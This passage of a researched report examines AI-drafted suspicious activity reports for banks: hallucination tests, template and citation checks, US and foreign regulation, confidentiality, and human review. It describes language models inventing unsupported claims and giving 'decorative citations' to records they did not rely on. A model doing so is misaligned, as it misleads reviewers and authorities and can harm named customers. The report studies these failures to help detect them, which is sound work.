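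Changing the judges also means that old and new scores can't be compared. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the 1,719-example grounding test, the top score was 83.6%. The test still uses the same prompts, but its judges and their instructions have changed, so the lower scores in 2025 aren't evidence that models got worse.

For its leaderboard, Vectara instead has each model summarise articles from an unpublished set and scores each summary with its HHEM classifier. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Tamber and colleagues describe a second leaderboard, scored with FaithJudge, that also covers question answering and writing from structured data, which is the closest of these tasks to a bank's.

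None of these rates applies to a customer file. The FACTS prompt writers were told to avoid mathematics, logical reasoning and expert knowledge, but writing a narrative requires adding up transfers and comparing them with a baseline. The tests also treat the supplied document as correct and complete, while a customer file may contain a superseded alert or lack an invoice.

### Figures filled in by code

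A model can't miscopy a figure that it never writes. The bank's software can calculate the figures from the database and insert them into a sentence with marked gaps:

```
In {month}, {customer} received {count} transfers totalling {total},
{multiple} times the expected level.
```

For Harbour Tile, the program divides $412,500 by $80,000 and prints 5.2. The model can still choose which sentences to use and write the text between them. The software must also reject any number the model writes itself, including numbers spelled out in words, or the model could write "fifty times" again in the next sentence.

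With this change, whoever writes the template decides what each gap means. If the programmer confuses the payer's account with the payee's, every narrative will reverse its payments. A correct number can still produce a false sentence, as in the KONTOGRAPH template, which cited "0 related payment(s)" until Abolfadl made it check the type of explanation first. The code also can't detect that the search missed a transfer, or that software has merged two customers called Maria Lindqvist, so in either case it will insert the wrong total.

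### A record identifier on every claim

The system can give each record an identifier and require the model to cite an identifier for every claim. A program then rejects any claim that cites no identifier or one that doesn't exist. The model has no suitable record to cite for a sentence such as "When asked, it could not explain the payments", so it must drop the sentence or cite an irrelevant record.

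Torres and colleagues tested this approach on triage, when an analyst decides whether to dismiss an alert, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the case. Their main dataset had more than 16 million synthetic transactions and 20,000 alerts, based on confidential data from the bank Spar Nord. They also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary payments. Where the data had dates, they trained on the earliest 70% of alerts, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the rest.

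For each alert, the system collects policy documents, the customer's profile, the reason for the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. The model recommends an action and explains it with citations. It must list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence. A program then checks that the identifiers exist and that amounts and dates match the records. If a check fails, the program sends the model a description of the error, such as a total that conflicts with a particular record, and the model tries again.

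The researchers compared six systems, three of which used a language model. Of the other three, a set of fixed rules escalated 78% of the suspicious alerts, but only 18% of its escalations were correct. A conventional model trained on summary features of each alert, such as the amounts and the number of counterparties, escalated 66% of the suspicious alerts, and 42% of its escalations were correct. A conventional model trained on the transaction graph escalated 71%, and 46% of its escalations were correct.

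| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Escalations that were right | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual faithfulness | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Wrong amounts, totals or dates | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
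| Invented policy | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Citation validity is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the evidence the model received, so checking it does not require reading the records. Evidence support is stricter because the cited record must contain the names and figures in the sentence. At an evidence support score of 0.88, about three sentences in a 25-sentence narrative would fail this test.

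A sentence can pass both tests and still be wrong. "Calder Trading sent $398,000 to Harbour Tile" reverses the payment, but it passes because the record it cites contains both names and the amount. "Maria Lindqvist is on a sanctions list" also passes because the alert contains her name and the words "sanctions list match". As with Alban's citations, a person still has to compare the sentence with the record.

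Most of the improvement came with retrieval. The checking program's contribution is unclear because Torres and colleagues applied it to all three language-model systems and did not test any of them without it. The program was supposed to reject every invented identifier, but it evidently let some errors through, since 38% of the citations from the model alone were still invalid.

There are other reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. The researchers tested a large and a small language model but do not name them or report their results separately. They wrote the policy library and the case notes themselves, so the evidence was probably tidier than in a real customer file. They define a rate of unsupported assertions, which would have been the most useful number for a due-diligence narrative, but give no result for it. No investigator reviewed the explanations. Even in the full system,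 47% of escalations were wrong, so many of its well-cited explanations gave reasons to suspect customers who were marked as innocent in the data.

### Changing the evidence to test the explanation

A model may cite a record it did not rely on. Torres and colleagues call these "decorative citations" and look for them with a counterfactual check, in which they change the evidence and run the model again.

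One version looks for a small, plausible change to the alert that reverses the recommendation:

f(a ⊕ δ) ≠ f(a)

Here a is the alert, δ is the change and f is the recommendation. If Harbour Tile had told the bank to expect $400,000 a month, receipts of $412,500 would be ordinary, so a system that calls them suspicious because of the baseline should then rate them as less suspicious. A separate set of rules or a scoring model has to confirm that the change matters. The full system found a valid change for 58% of alerts, compared with 41% for retrieval alone.

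The other version removes an important record. If the system cited the payment to Calder Trading as its reason for concern, the researchers would delete that payment and see whether the model stopped citing it and revised its explanation. This test produced the score of 0.76 for counterfactual faithfulness, so roughly a quarter of the explanations did not change as they should have. The full system runs much the same checks as it works, so it had an advantage on both measures.

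The check also requires judgement about which records should matter. If the researchers removed one of Harbour Tile's 14 transfers, the case would still merit investigation, so keeping the recommendation would be correct.

Counterfactual checks are better at finding bad reasoning than false facts. If the expected turnover were changed to $400,000 and the draft still had "fifty times", the error would be obvious. But the sanctions claim would pass even though the alert behind it is out of date. The model writes that Lindqvist is on a sanctions list only when the alert is in the prompt, so the claim depends on its evidence as it should.

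### Deleting claims that fail

A second pass can remove unsupported claims before a reviewer sees the draft. A judge model compares each claim with the retrieved context, and the software deletes any that the judge finds unsupported. This should catch the failed explanation, and also the fifty-fold multiple if the judge does the arithmetic.

The judge will also delete some sound claims. Suppose a batch of drafts has 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, and the judge makes mistakes as often as GPT-5 did in the FACTS comparison. It would delete 34 of the unsupported claims and about 260 of the 950 sound ones, which is more than a quarter. The share of unsupported claims would fall from 5% to a little over 2%. A single claim is easier to judge than a long answer, so a real system should do better. Still, when unsupported claims are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can remove more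 sound claims than unsupported ones.

Crossing out a failed claim is safer than deleting it silently, because a reviewer who can still see "could not explain the payments" might look into it and find the invoices.

Uddin (2026), in *SCAFDS*, proposes deleting claims by how much they contributed to the fraud detector's result. The system scores banks for the risk that fraud will spread between them and has GPT-4o draft a SAR on those with high scores. It suppresses any assertion without a large enough attribution value, a number for how strongly one piece of data influenced the detector. The thresholds are:

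- for a suspicious transaction, a SHAP value in the top 30%;
- for a relationship between two banks, a value of at least 0.05 for how often fraud at one accompanies fraud at the other;
- for a pattern over time, an attention weight (how heavily the detector relied on one point in the transaction history) above 0.063.

Uddin generated reports from synthetic data, but the results don't show that the suppression works. The main result, that 60% of assertions are traceable to a value above the threshold, is the average of 30%, 50% and 100% for the three rules. The 30% follows from setting the first threshold at the top 30%, and Uddin acknowledges that the rates are fixed "by construction". If the system had suppressed every assertion based on a value below the threshold, the overall figure would have been 100%. The paper also has no comparison with reports drafted without the thresholds.

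Only 57.7% of the amounts, institution identifiers and date ranges in the generated reports matched the data, although ordinary code could have copied these details.

Even with better testing, the proposal would have a more basic problem, because an attribution value measures how much an input influenced a risk score, not whether a statement about that input is true. The rule could allow "Receipts were fifty times the expected level" because receipts strongly influenced the score, even though the multiple is wrong. It would also suppress the ten invoices, the main fact in the customer's favour, if the detector never used them, because they would have no attribution value.

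### Saying what is missing

The system can tell the model when expected information was not found, rather than leave a gap for it to fill. This requires a list of what a file should contain, such as the source of funds, supporting invoices and any contact with the customer about the payments. Software checks for each item and adds a line to the prompt if it finds nothing. The model can then write that no record of customer contact was found, where it might otherwise have invented a customer's failed attempt to explain the payments. An item that is not on the list can still go unmentioned.

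The wording matters because a careless "not on file" would turn an omission into a false claim that sounds as if somebody had checked. "No invoices on file" would be false for Harbour Tile, because the invoices are in a case folder that the search doesn't cover. "The customer database contains no invoices for these transfers" is true, and a reviewer can tell from it that there may be other places to look.

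Alerts need similar treatment. A query that asks only for alerts will return Lindqvist's without its outcome, so the bank can write one that always asks for both:

```
MATCH (c:Customer {name: "Harbour Tile Ltd"})
      <-[:OWNS]-(p:Person)-[:HAS_ALERT]->(a:Alert)
OPTIONAL MATCH (a)-[:HAS_OUTCOME]->(o:Outcome)
RETURN p.name, a.text, coalesce(o.result, "no outcome found")
```

With OPTIONAL, the query returns every alert linked to an owner and prints "no outcome found" where no outcome is linked. Without it, the database would return only alerts that have an outcome, and an alert still awaiting review would be left out of the narrative. For Lindqvist, the query would print "no outcome found" because the clearance note is in the same unlinked folder as the invoices. Better queries can't make up for missing links, which also limits the good results for graph retrieval.

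### The Harbour Tile draft, revised

The table shows what each change would do to the four faults if the bank made no other change.

| Change | "Fifty times" | "Could not explain" | Sanctions claim | Missing invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures filled in by code | Corrected | Remains | Remains | Remain missing |
| Identifier on every claim | Remains, with valid citations | Rejected, unless the model cites an irrelevant record | Remains, with a valid citation | Remain missing |
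| Unsupported claims deleted | Deleted, if the judge does the arithmetic | Deleted | Remains | Remain missing |
| Statements of what is missing | Remains | Probably replaced by a true statement | Remains | Reported as not found |
| Outcomes returned with alerts | Remains | Remains | Softened | Remain missing |

With all five changes, the draft might read as follows. The letters and numbers in brackets are record identifiers.

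> Harbour Tile Ltd, a customer since 2021, imports tiles [C1]. Maria Lindqvist owns 60% [C2]. Screening software raised a sanctions alert on her name [A1], and the customer database contains no outcome for it. Expected turnover is $80,000 a month [C3]. In May 2026 the company received $412,500, 5.2 times the expected turnover, in 14 transfers from three senders [T1–T14], and sent $398,000 to Calder Trading [T15]. The database contains no invoices for these transfers and no record that anyone asked the company about them.

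Every sentence is now true, and the draft would score 1.0 for faithfulness. An officer who read it in a filed report could still wrongly conclude that the owner has an unresolved sanctions alert, although an analyst cleared it, and that all 14 transfers lack invoices, although ten have them. Context recall is still 0.80 because none of the five changes added a new record.

Fixing both problems requires linking the case folder to the database and recording the analyst's decision as the outcome of the alert. The same query would then return "false match", and a program could count the invoices and fill in "The company supplied invoices for 10 of the 14 transfers." The template should require that sentence, because a model that receives the invoices may still fail to mention them.

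## What do regulators require of a report that a model helped to write?

US law has no separate standard for a suspicious activity report drafted by a language model. The bank is as responsible for the report as if an employee had written it. No US rule on these reports explicitly requires human review, but the bank needs that review because it has its own duty to decide what it suspects and to describe that correctly.

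The law on reports is detailed and mostly old. US regulators' publications on generative AI are recent and almost entirely non-binding, and law firms and vendors have sometimes drawn conclusions from them that go beyond the official texts.

### The duty to report

The rule for banks is section 1020.320 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The text cited here is from eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the government's online edition. A bank must report transactions that total at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

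- the money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to disguise money that does;
- the transaction is designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts.

The last ground fits Harbour Tile best, and two of the draft's errors bear directly on it. The draft invented a statement that the company could not explain its payments, which would help to satisfy the legal test, although nobody had asked the company anything. The draft also left out invoices that may explain ten of the 14 transfers. These invoices are among the available facts because the test covers what the bank knows, whether or not its software retrieved it. The other four transfers might still justify a report, but the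 bank would have to consider the invoices before deciding that.

A draft can also give a reason for filing that does not meet the legal standard. In October 2025 FinCEN (2025) and the banking agencies answered four common questions about SARs. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank need not file merely because a transaction is close to the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash. The bank must file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect something unlawful. A narrative that gave only the size of a $9,800 deposit would therefore leave out why the bank suspected anything unlawful.

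The bank must file the report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. According to FFIEC's manual, an automated alert does not start this period by itself, because the bank first needs a chance to review it. If the bank had not identified a suspect on the day of detection, it may take another 30 days to do so, up to 60 in total. If an analyst recognised the Harbour Tile pattern on 3 June 2026, the report would be due by 3 July, and the rule allows no extra time for correcting a bad draft. If the laundering is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

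The rule requires the bank to complete the report but does not list what a narrative must contain. That detail comes from the form's instructions and FinCEN's 2003 guidance on narratives, which apply to every report, including those that a model drafts.

Record-keeping rules are stricter. The bank must keep a copy of the report and its supporting documents for five years, and the law treats those documents as part of the filing. An invented telephone call has no supporting document, so a request for the file could expose it years later. The rule doesn't mention prompts, rejected drafts or records of what a model retrieved, but keeping them is prudent because they show where a sentence came from.

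### When a filed report is wrong

FinCEN's filing instructions distinguish between correcting an error in a report and amending it with new information. In both cases, the bank marks the new report as a correction or amendment, gives the number of the original, completes the whole form again and describes the changes in the narrative. If the bank filed the claim that Maria Lindqvist is on a sanctions list and then found the clearance note, it would have to follow this procedure. A correction cannot undo anything an investigator has already done based on the first version.

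Lindqvist would probably never find out, because the bank is not allowed to tell her about the report. The rule also protects the bank and its staff from liability to "any person" for making it. US courts have disagreed about how far the underlying statute protects a careless or malicious filer. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), a federal appeals court in New York found no requirement of good faith. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the appeals court in Atlanta required a good-faith suspicion that somebody may have broken the law. Neither case involved software. A bank that filed drafts unread might find it harder to show good faith under the Atlanta court's approach, but that is not settled.

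This protection makes sense as a way to encourage reporting. It also means that the person most harmed by an invented claim cannot correct it, so the bank has to find the error itself.

The protection does not stop the government from penalising the bank. The best precedent for penalising poor narratives is the case against Alpine Securities, a brokerage subject to a similar rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued Alpine in 2017, and a court found about 2,700 violations. Many of Alpine's narratives left out warning signs in its own files, such as a company's history as a shell or a customer's legal troubles. Alpine had also failed to file some reports and to keep some supporting documents. The court imposed a $12 million penalty, which an appeals court upheld in 2020.

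Alpine is an uncomfortable precedent for a bank that relies on faithfulness scores, because the narratives in that case were defective in that they omitted information, and faithfulness scores do not measure omissions.

The largest penalties have been for failures much broader than errors in individual reports. In 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for running an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme and failing to report suspicious transactions. According to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), enforcement in the first half of 2026 continued to focus on whether companies had robust and effective programmes. A wrong date in one report is unlikely to bring a penalty on that scale, but the risk is greater if a drafting system makes the same mistake in hundreds of reports.

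### What US regulators have said about AI

FinCEN's questions and answers of October 2025 do not discuss AI drafts. KPMG's *FinCEN FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reporting* lists their topics as transactions that may be structured to avoid a cash report, reviews of continuing activity, the timetable for reporting such activity, and the documentation of decisions not to file. FinCEN answered that no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to file. If an analyst dismisses an alert because of a model's summary, there may therefore be no written explanation for anyone to check later.

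FinCEN went further in April 2026, when it proposed new requirements for anti-money-laundering programmes. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as fundamental reform, with more effective results for firms and law enforcement. The proposal would count certain innovative work in a bank's favour if it produces "demonstrable outputs". Its examples are "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools", as quoted in *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Federated learning lets several institutions train a model without pooling their data. The proposal also expressly discusses generative AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

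This encourages the use of AI but sets no standard for the accuracy of what the AI writes. It is also only a proposal. Comments closed on 9 June, and the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued a final version. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a matching proposal in April. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no final rule following that proposal.

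The Federal Reserve added its own proposal in July, under which supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and less on "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This distinction could matter a lot for AI drafts. An investigator who transposes two digits has made an isolated error, but a template that swaps payer and payee repeats its error in every report until somebody notices. An examiner could reasonably call that systemic even if each report looked only slightly wrong.

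The official text that comes closest to covering the drafting of narratives is a framework the OCC published on 4 November 2026 for examiners looking at how banks use "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The OCC adopted that term after an executive order that autumn, but the framework covers ordinary AI. It applies mainly to generative systems and to agents, which can take actions as well as produce text.

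The framework's main idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model limited to "internal drafting assistance". A SAR narrative is drafted internally, but it goes to the authorities, names a person and is hard to take back. The same model may therefore deserve a low rating when it summarises a file for a colleague and a higher one when it drafts a narrative for filing. This is an interpretation of the OCC's general approach, as the OCC does not discuss that case.

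Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two forms of human oversight in the framework. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A "human on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. For SARs, the first would mean that a reviewer approves each narrative before filing, while the second could mean that someone watches error rates and stops the system if they rise. The framework leaves the choice to the bank, based on the possible consequences, whether they can be reversed, and the volume of work. It also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, so an average faithfulness score would not be enough.

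Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. The OCC itself followed the stricter form of oversight when it prepared the framework with the help of AI. According to a footnote, a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content.

Banks may still have to explain their arrangements. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC also supported a "measured approach" to generative AI in spring 2026, one that keeps human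 oversight in the workflow, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). So although no rule explicitly requires human review of SAR drafts, a bank without it should expect difficult questions from its examiner.

### The end of the 2011 model risk guidance

For 15 years, US banks tested and documented their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A vendor that advertises a drafting tool as "SR 11-7 compliant" is therefore citing withdrawn guidance.

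The replacement, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model risk principles apply to anti-money-laundering systems, where readers might otherwise have looked first for guidance.

The new guidance defines a "model" as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. A drafting system usually combines several kinds of software, and the definition awkwardly covers some of them but not others.

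| Part of the system | Within the April 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| Statistical model that scores accounts for suspicious activity | Yes |
| Code that adds up transfers and fills in a template | No, because it follows fixed rules |
| Language model that writes the narrative | No, because it is generative AI |
| Language model that judges the narrative | No, for the same reason |
| Small classifier that scores whether a record supports a claim | Arguable |

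The guidance covers the part that decides which customers look suspicious, but not the part that describes them to the authorities. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it.

The agencies promised to ask "in the near future" for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, but the OCC's bulletins up to 2 December include no such request. The November framework gives partial guidance by suggesting that some principles of model risk management may also be useful for generative systems.

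### What lawyers, consultants and the trade press infer

American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out of the model risk guidance because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, not because it needs no governance. The first claim is close to the agencies' own explanation. The second is an inference, but a sound one for SARs, because the duty to report correctly never depended on that guidance.

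RegTech Analyst's *FinCEN's AI signal is reshaping AML compliance now* makes the bolder claim that keeping a manual process out of familiarity may now be the weaker choice in many cases. It relies on a passage in FinCEN's fact sheet. When deciding whether to take enforcement action against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, including AI, that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. The article accepts that this doesn't endorse every product on the market. The passage also doesn't show that a manual process is deficient, and a tool that fills reports with unsupported claims would be poor evidence of effectiveness.

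Such readings also call for caution because many of the proposal's most important expectations, including those on innovation, are in the preamble and not in the text of the rule, as the consultancy K2 Integrity notes in *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*. Their weight in an examination or enforcement case is uncertain, and would remain so even if FinCEN adopted the proposal unchanged.

The common advice to keep a "human in the loop" for SARs also belongs in this category. It is good advice, but its legal basis is a general duty on the bank. Anyone who says that a US rule specifically requires a person to read an AI-drafted SAR should be able to cite the section.

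### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore

UK law comes closer to placing a particular person between the draft and the authorities. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff report suspicions to their firm's nominated officer. The officer commits an offence, which can carry a prison sentence, by failing to pass on a well-founded suspicion to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. The act does not require the officer to check every sentence of a report, but the risk of prison is a strong reason to read it.

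A false claim can also have quicker effects in the UK, where some reports ask for consent to carry out a transaction. The agency has seven working days to respond, and if it refuses, the firm normally has to hold the transaction for up to 31 more days. An invented detail could therefore make an honest tile importer miss a payment to its supplier. The act protects the firm from civil claims over such a report if it made the report in good faith, though some US courts have declined to require good faith for similar protection.

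The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024 and applicable from 10 July 2027, does mention both AI and human review, but for a different step. Article 76 allows firms to use AI in making decisions, but requires "meaningful human intervention" when the decision is to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, or change the depth of due diligence. Filing a suspicion report is not on that list. A European bank that used the Harbour Tile draft to reclassify the company as high-risk would need a person to intervene in that decision. If the bank put the same text into a suspicion report, the need for review would again come from its general responsibility. The article also lets customers ask for an explanation of an AI-assisted decision and challenge it, with an exception for suspicion reports, so secrecy limits the customer's remedies there as well.

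Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that expressly cover generative AI and agents. The model risk guidance that US agencies issued five months later leaves out both. Singapore's banks also have less time than US banks to check a draft, because they must normally report a suspicion within five business days of establishing it.

### Who may see a draft

The US rule prohibits a bank, its staff and its agents from disclosing a SAR or "any information that would reveal the existence of a SAR". Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to avoid tipping off the subject, who might destroy evidence, move the money or flee. Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime.

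The prohibition still allows a bank to ask its customer questions. In September 2026 FinCEN and the banking agencies issued a joint statement on how banks can discuss suspicious activity with customers without revealing a report. The bank could ask Harbour Tile about the four transfers that had no invoices, as long as it gave no hint that it had filed or might file a SAR. The company's answer would be a far better basis for a sentence about its explanation than a model's guess.

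The rule is harder to apply to outside models. It allows disclosure to FinCEN, law enforcement and examiners, and some sharing within the bank's corporate group, but it has no provision for a company that hosts a language model. Banks can argue that such a company acts as their agent and is bound by the same secrecy, but that is an inference and depends on the details. If the provider stores prompts, lets its staff read some of them or trains on them, it creates a risk that the bank could avoid by running a model on its own machines. The agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September and extended the comment period in November, so this area may change.

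The wording of a prompt can also reveal a SAR. The rule allows a bank to disclose the "underlying facts, transactions, and documents" behind a SAR, provided that nobody involved learns of the report. A list of Harbour Tile's transfers does not reveal a SAR, but attaching the instruction "Draft a SAR on Harbour Tile" comes close to disclosing one. Drafts that the bank decides not to file are no safer to share. When FinCEN adopted the current confidentiality rule in 2010, it explained that documents showing that a bank did not file a SAR also need protection, because otherwise a bank's refusal to produce a SAR would reveal that one exists.

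These limits help to explain why there is so little public evidence on error rates. A university cannot simply collect 500 filed narratives, hire annotators and compare each sentence with the customer's records. Even where a bank may lawfully share the underlying transactions, privacy law and its own caution make sharing difficult. Researchers have mostly worked around the problem. Nie and colleagues used synthetic customers, Torres and colleagues built synthetic data from a bank's confidential records, and OCBC tested explanations of alerts inside the bank.

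Confidentiality is a weaker reason for publishing no figures at all. A bank's own investigators may read its SARs, so they can count the unsupported claims in a random sample of drafts. Reporting, for example, that 7% of claims in 200 drafts lacked support would not identify any customer or reveal any particular report, and FinCEN already publishes totals of the reports it receives. The bank's lawyers would have to agree, and outside researchers could not check the count against the files, but the figure would still be more informative than anything now available about AI-drafted SARs.

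## What should a person check before the draft is filed?

A reviewer should compare every claim in a draft with the bank's own systems, then search the customer's file for facts that the draft leaves out. Reading the draft alone is not enough, because most errors in these drafts are plausible. People also tend to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow incorrect advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag. A reviewer of the Harbour Tile draft might accept the sanctions claim without checking it, and never look for the invoices because the draft doesn't mention them.

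### Experts who accept wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

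Physicians given sound suggestions scored 84.9% on average for their reasoning, and their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those given partly flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, and their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group got about 62% of those cases right. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. But the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect help from the good suggestions as well as harm from the bad ones.

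Experience partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

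These results may not carry over fully to bank investigators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks like their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also found no sign that physicians in a real-world trial had copied a model's assessments into their notes. Unlike a diagnosis, a due-diligence narrative consists mostly of claims that a bank's reviewer can look up.

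Incentives help people reject faulty AI answers, but only partly. In logic-puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, incentives raised the share rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost.

### Checking a text with and without its records

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested people on a task closer to a bank's. They altered some statements in a research paper about an AI system's work so that they misrepresented the results, then gave reviewers an hour to find the errors. Four reviewers who had only the paper and the code behind it reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. Four others, who also had the detailed records of the research and an AI model that could search them, reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched. The other 19 may have been false alarms or real errors that nobody had planted.

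The groups were very small, and the successful one had both better records and a helper, so the test can't separate their effects. A related experiment suggests that the records matter a lot. The researchers altered 25 of 50 claims and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the research records and 0.268 with only the report. A reviewer who reads a narrative without opening the customer's file is at a similar disadvantage.

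Radiologists did much better on short reports with familiar kinds of errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 200 reports with planted errors, including omissions and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones found 80.0%. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. So review can work well, at least when the reviewer knows the subject and the text is short.

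Checking works only if people do it. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used generative AI for clinical documents said they checked 70% of its output line by line, and those who trusted it more tended to check less. Nearly two thirds had found an error that could have affected a patient. The true rate may be lower, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. In *GhostCite* (2026), a study of false citations, 86.7% of survey respondents said they verified citations, but 41.5% admitted to risky practices.

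### Citations, highlights and warnings

Some aids make a draft easier to check, while others only make it more convincing. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people using AI for tasks such as shopping, quizzes and medical questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave citations. Explanations on their own could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The review suggests that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it seem complete.

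A citation only helps if the reviewer opens it and reads closely. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, give the example of a summary that valued a "life insurance policy" at $10 million. The cited testimony included the $10 million figure but nothing about life insurance. A lawyer who looked only for the figure would have approved the sentence.

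*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to fix an error when fixing it took extra effort. The link to the record should therefore open the exact passage with one click.

Highlighting is harder to assess. Farzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting the source text raised legal experts' trust and cut their editing time. The experts may have checked more efficiently, or just checked less. Blanchard and colleagues report that marking the words a model was least confident about has changed people's behaviour. In a narrative, these marks could draw attention away from claims that accurately repeat a wrong record, such as the one about sanctions.

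General warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" had weak and mixed effects in the same review. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better and helped people spot errors in three kinds of task. For Harbour Tile, a useful warning would be "This system does not search case folders, so alerts may appear without their outcomes."

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

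In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the use of automated penalties in the welfare system. The government had paid 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000) for it. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), the report cited academic papers that did not exist and attributed a made-up quotation to a federal judge.

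Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors. He first noticed a book attributed to a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field.

Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and replaced the report with a corrected version, which disclosed that a generative AI system had helped to write it. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion".

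The letter doesn't identify which checks the firm skipped, so the case is better evidence of what can happen without proper review than of what a careful reviewer would miss. Someone could have discovered that a book was invented by searching for its title. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes a more common and harder problem, in which a real source does not support the claim attached to it.

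*Who Checks the Citations?* counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, even though courts had punished lawyers for them. In those cases and in Deloitte's, people outside the firm could read the document and look up its sources. A SAR is confidential, so the reviewer inside the bank may be the last person able to compare the narrative with the full file before anyone uses it.

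### A review procedure

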